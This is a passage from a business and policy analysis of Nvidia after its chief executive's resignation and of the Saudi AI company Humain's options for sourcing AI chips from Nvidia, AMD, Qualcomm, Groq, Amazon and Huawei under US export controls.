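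Prices are less likely to change. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in the last quarter and expects to keep 71 or 72 cents in the current one. It can afford discounts, but its quarterly sales have more than doubled in a year, so it has little reason to offer them, whoever is in charge.

### What has happened since

Nvidia published its quarterly results on November 17, five days after Huang resigned. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. The quarter ended on October 25, before the first report about Alice Huang, so the results cannot show whether Nvidia lost business because of the scandal.

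Nvidia's forecasts are better evidence. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, 12% more than the quarter before, although the weekly increase is only about 4% because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that managers also raised their growth forecast for the next financial year, which covers most of 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Nvidia would hardly have raised that forecast if it expected customers to cancel because of its chief executive.

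On the call, Kress described the past month as "business as usual" and said customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us". Such assurances were to be expected from an interim chief executive, but she also gave details that matter to a buyer. She said Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, its product plans are set until 2028, and hyperscalers got Vera Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans without its founder but had yet to show who would decide on the next ones. That fits the analysts' expectation that new Gulf deals were at more risk than old ones.

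Some Gulf business leaders were warmer toward Huang than Nvidia's board was. The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported on November 12 that the Saudi investor Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed and Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property developer Damac, thought losing him would be a mistake. Neither man speaks for Humain or the Saudi government, so their support is stronger evidence about Huang's standing among Gulf investors than about any chip order.

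Humain signed the GPU loan on November 8, ten days after the first New York Times report and on the same day that Huang admitted to Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful. Neither Humain nor its state lender was alarmed enough to wait. This is only limited evidence, because they had been working on the financing since January and Nvidia's board still supported Huang when they signed.

The first delivery that could reveal a problem is the installation of the 6,000 HGX B300 chips, which EconoTimes reported would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. There seem to be no public reports that it has started, been delayed or been cancelled. Humain has until December 31 to begin on schedule. Even a late start would be hard to blame on Nvidia's leadership, because many Saudi projects were already behind schedule before November.

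The Vera Rubin agreements are a better test because they were unsigned when Huang left. The American customer wants its chips in June 2027, so it probably has to sign within the next few months to leave time for manufacturing and a license. A delay would also make the chips less attractive, since Nvidia plans to release an improved version, Vera Rubin Ultra, in 2027. A few weeks without new announcements after the resignation are no sign that Humain or Nvidia has lost interest, since they went six months between their first and second sets of plans and eleven between the second and third.

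## Whether Saudi Arabia could use other chips

Humain could run much of its business on chips from AMD or Qualcomm, and it has already installed some from both. That makes it less dependent on Nvidia's decisions, whoever runs the company. Using these chips does little to reduce the risk from US export policy, because AMD and Qualcomm are American too.

### AMD and Cisco

AMD announced its agreement with Humain on May 13, 2025, the same day Nvidia announced its own. AMD (2025) put the investment at up to $10 billion for 500 MW over five years, at sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States. That is $20 million per MW, close to what Humain's later deals imply for a building and its chips together. AMD also expected "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026, which was a modest target. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and about 200 of AMD's MI355X chips can reach two exaflops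 at the low precision that suits running models.

In November 2025, Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, joined AMD and Humain in planning a joint venture of up to 1 GW by 2030. The 1 GW probably includes the earlier 500 MW. The first phase was to use 100 MW of MI450 chips and start operating in 2026, according to AMD (2025). AMD and Cisco are the venture's exclusive technology partners, so Nvidia presumably cannot supply the venture's GPUs.

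Humain had already contracted to supply the first 100 MW to Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generating models, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). Some customers will therefore accept AMD chips, although Luma is not a typical customer, because Humain led a $900 million investment in it that same week and AMD's venture arm took part.

The chips and dates have since changed. On August 31, 2026, AMD (2026) announced that Humain was serving customers with MI355X chips, an older generation than the MI450, on a Cisco network. It did not give the system's size. The next phase is up to 250 MW of the MI400 series, which includes the MI450. The first of these chips should enter service in the second half of 2027. AMD says the 1 GW is still on track, although the newer chips are arriving later than first planned.

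### Qualcomm, Groq and Amazon

Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, announced in October 2025 that Humain was aiming for 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026 (Qualcomm, 2025). Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Humain was the company's first data-center customer.

Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* reported the only delivery with a published size, and it was of an older product. The most powerful version of the AI 100 draws 150 watts, so 1,024 of them would need about 0.15 MW, less than a thousandth of the planned capacity.

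The AI200 was at the sampling stage in June 2026, with the first customer deployments due later that year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026). Samples of the AI250 will follow in mid-2027. Counterpoint also put Qualcomm's 2026 data-center revenue at $300 million. At the price per megawatt implied by Humain's GPU loan, that would pay for about 26 MW, even if Humain were the only buyer. Amon expected the Humain deal to bring in revenue in fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research. That fiscal year starts around October 2026, so large deliveries were unlikely to begin earlier.

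Groq, a California chip company, has far more equipment in the kingdom. In December 2024 it flew in hundreds of racks holding tens of thousands of its chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia*. The data center, in Dammam, has served customers since February 2025, and Groq describes it as part of a $1.5 billion Saudi commitment. At about 240 watts per chip, 20,000 chips would draw nearly 5 MW, more than four times the power of Humain's Nvidia cloud in September 2026. Aramco's digital subsidiary set up the site with Groq, so the site may be among the computing assets Aramco is contributing to Humain.

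Groq is no longer much of an alternative to Nvidia, however. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with other senior staff.

Some of the accelerators in Amazon's Riyadh AI Zone will be its own Trainium chips, though the share is unpublished. Amazon designs these chips for its own cloud, so customers in Riyadh could rent them, but Humain probably could not order them for its other sites.

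| Supplier | Largest plan | Known to be in service | Next step with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips in two countries, or 1.4 to 2 GW | 1.1 MW in Humain's cloud (September 2026) | 14 MW from late 2026, then 70 MW in mid-2027 |
| AMD, with Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | MI355X system of undisclosed size | Up to 250 MW from 2027 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW | 1,024 older accelerators, about 0.15 MW | First AI200 systems, due from late 2026 |
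| Groq | $1.5 billion; no figure in MW | Tens of thousands of chips, perhaps 5 MW or more | None found |
| Amazon's Trainium | Part of up to 150,000 accelerators | None reported | Part of up to 50 MW by 2028 |

If Humain fully carried out the largest plans, Nvidia would account for 54% to 63% of the capacity that AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia have announced. Its share inside Saudi Arabia would be lower, because some of the 600,000 chips are for American sites. In the nearer term, AMD's planned capacity is larger, at up to 250 MW. That is about three times the maximum of 84 MW in Humain's October plan with Nvidia, but AMD has not said how much of the 250 MW Humain has ordered.

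### Training is harder to move than inference

Changing suppliers is hardest for customers who train large models. A training run can last for months, and one faulty chip among thousands can hold up all the others. Engineers are reluctant to change chips because a software bug, or a small difference in how the new chips round numbers, could waste the whole run.

Inference is much easier to divide up. Each request needs anything from a single chip to a rack of them, and requests don't depend on each other. Humain can put AMD servers next to Nvidia ones and send each request to whichever is free. OODA Loop describes Nvidia as the leader in training, while Groq competes on inference speed.

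Inference also needs a different balance of hardware. To generate an answer, a chip has to read much of the model from memory again for each new piece of text, so the size and speed of the memory often matter more than the speed of the arithmetic. A rack of Qualcomm's AI200s has 43 terabytes of memory, according to Counterpoint. That is about twice as much as a Vera Rubin rack has, but it is the slower, cheaper kind used in phones and laptops. Qualcomm is betting that many customers will accept slower memory if each answer costs less.

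### Software, networks and racks

Most AI developers use a library such as PyTorch instead of writing CUDA code themselves. The library passes the work to lower-level programs for a particular maker's chips. AMD's equivalent of CUDA, ROCm, also supports PyTorch, so a common open model may run on AMD chips with few changes. AMD also has tools that translate much CUDA code automatically.

The difficult part of switching chips is rewriting the short programs that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips. These programs do the heaviest calculations, and a direct translation may work but run slowly. A laboratory with its own training software has much more of this code to rewrite and test than a ministry running an open model.

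Qualcomm agreed in June 2026 to buy Modular, a startup whose software lets the same program run on different makers' chips. Modular's co-founder Tim Davis calls it "the portable alternative to Nvidia's software stack" in Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026). According to Counterpoint, Qualcomm claims that Modular lets Qualcomm chips match the inference performance of CUDA. Humain should test that claim on its own models before relying on it, because Qualcomm has hardly any large installations that could prove it.

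The network has to change along with the chips. Humain's first Nvidia order came with InfiniBand, while its AMD system uses Cisco's Ethernet equipment. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Qualcomm planned to use Ethernet between its systems and PCIe, a standard computer connection, inside them. PCIe is much slower than the links in Nvidia's large racks, which is another reason the Qualcomm systems suit inference better than training. Operators can't usefully combine AMD and Nvidia GPUs to train one large model, so if Humain divides a site between the two suppliers, its largest training customer can use only one supplier's part.

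The difference between Nvidia's and AMD's racks matters mostly if the building is already finished. AMD's Helios rack for the MI400 series holds 72 GPUs and uses liquid cooling, like Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, but is about twice as wide. The substation and chillers could serve either. Contractors would have to change the floor plan and the pipes and power connections to each rack, which would cost much less at the design stage than in a full data hall.

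### Customers who want Nvidia

Humain has the most freedom to use other chips in its own AI services and in finished products, because a customer who pays for a model's answers may never know which chip produced them. One such product is "AI in a Box", a turnkey system that Humain announced with AMD, according to Middle East AI News (2026). Humain has the least freedom with a tenant like xAI, whose planned data center is for Nvidia chips, because customers who rent whole machines choose the chip.

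Humain can also use its investments to attract customers. Amin says its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom, Hancock reports. Humain could also ask those startups to use AMD chips. But a startup that spends Humain's money on Humain's computers brings in less new revenue than an outside customer.

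### Why AMD doesn't solve the license problem

AMD has its own chief executive and waiting list, so Humain could buy more from AMD if Nvidia made it wait longer or offered worse terms, and Nvidia's sales staff know this. AMD would be less help in a general chip shortage, because both companies rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced chips and buy fast memory from the same few suppliers. Qualcomm's AI200 would at least avoid the shortage of fast memory.

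But the Commerce Department can stop AMD's shipments as easily as Nvidia's. AMD listed government actions, including export rules and licensing, as the first risk in its May 2025 and August 2026 announcements about Humain. AMD's plans for 2027 may also need a new approval, since 250 MW of its newer chips would exceed Humain's allowance (at most about 115 MW of GB300s) even if Humain bought nothing more from Nvidia.

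Saudi Arabia could partly get around the rules by buying weaker American chips. Counterpoint reports that Qualcomm is designing versions of its chips for China that stay below the US performance limits. Humain might be able to import similar chips with a simpler license or none, but it would need more of them to do the same work. Washington could also lower the limits, as it did in October 2023 to stop sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China.

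A change of ownership might reduce the policy risk more than a change of supplier. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which could help it keep its license exemption after April 2027. Soliman told Hancock that Humain is also seeking outside investors, partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Such an arrangement could cover both Nvidia and AMD chips. Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain in November raised money but did not bring in an American owner.

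### Chinese chips

Chinese chips are the only large alternative to American chips, and Huawei is the best-known supplier. Buying Chinese chips would put Humain's access to American ones at risk.

Huawei's limited supply is also a problem. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Production has probably grown since, but so has Chinese demand, especially while the United States restricts Nvidia's sales there. A Saudi order for tens of thousands of chips would have to compete with China's own AI companies.

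Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-GPU Nvidia Blackwell rack but used almost four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. Cheap Saudi power would reduce the cost of the extra electricity, but Humain would also need 2.3 times as many megawatts of data-center capacity, at roughly $10 million per megawatt. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system widens the gap, although Huawei has newer chips as well. Customers would also have to move their software to Huawei's platform.

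The legal risk is even more serious. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and comparable Chinese chips. *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the guidance effectively bans companies, including non-American ones, from using, selling, financing or servicing these chips. BIS reasons that the chips were probably designed or made with American technology in breach of export rules, so a company that knowingly uses them also breaks the rules. BIS would find it hard to seize Huawei servers in Riyadh, but it could easily refuse Humain's next export license if the company used them.

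In October 2025, Amin said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said in an interview published by The Japan Times (2025). The Commerce Department approved the first chip exports to Humain three weeks later.

Humain's public promise covers only its purchases from one company. Amin did not mention other Chinese chipmakers or Chinese AI models. G42 went further by agreeing to remove Chinese equipment it already had. Humain's license may be stricter, but its terms are secret. The promise does not bind other Saudi companies, and Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023.

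Saudi Arabia could still threaten to buy Chinese chips if the United States refused to sell it American ones. The threat would be weak in 2027, when Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips, but stronger if Huawei's production grew and the United States kept refusing.

### Moving the 70 MW to AMD

If Humain decided in early January 2027 to use AMD's MI400 systems for the 70 MW it has planned for Vera Rubin, it would need about 21,000 GPUs in roughly 290 racks, assuming the AMD systems drew the same power per chip as Vera Rubin.

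| Step | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Land, grid connection and substation | Stay the same |
| Main cooling plant | Probably stays the same, after engineers check temperatures and flow |
| Data hall layout, pipes and rack power | New design for wider racks |
| Chip order and delivery slot | New contract with AMD or a server maker |
| Network | New design, probably with Cisco Ethernet |
| Export license | Same requirement and reviewing agencies, but a new application |
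| Checks on tenants' owners | Stay the same for the same tenants |
| Customers' software | Port, tune and test again |
| Customer agreements | New terms, and the American customer could refuse |

The switch would almost certainly miss the American customer's June 2027 target. AMD does not expect its first MI400 capacity in Saudi Arabia before the second half of 2027, and a license review as long as Humain's first would last until mid-July. If the exporter had already applied to ship the Vera Rubin chips, Humain would also lose the time officials had spent on that application.

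Humain might avoid a completely new order by taking 70 MW from the 250 MW that the joint venture already plans. AMD and Cisco would have to agree, and the venture would have less capacity for its other customers.

The American customer's 50 MW would be the hardest part to switch to other chips. EconoTimes reports that it is specifically for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and the customer may have written its software for Nvidia chips. Humain has more control over the other 20 MW, which is for its own cloud. It could use AMD chips there for inference and keep Nvidia chips for the 50 MW, though the cloud might still open a few months late.
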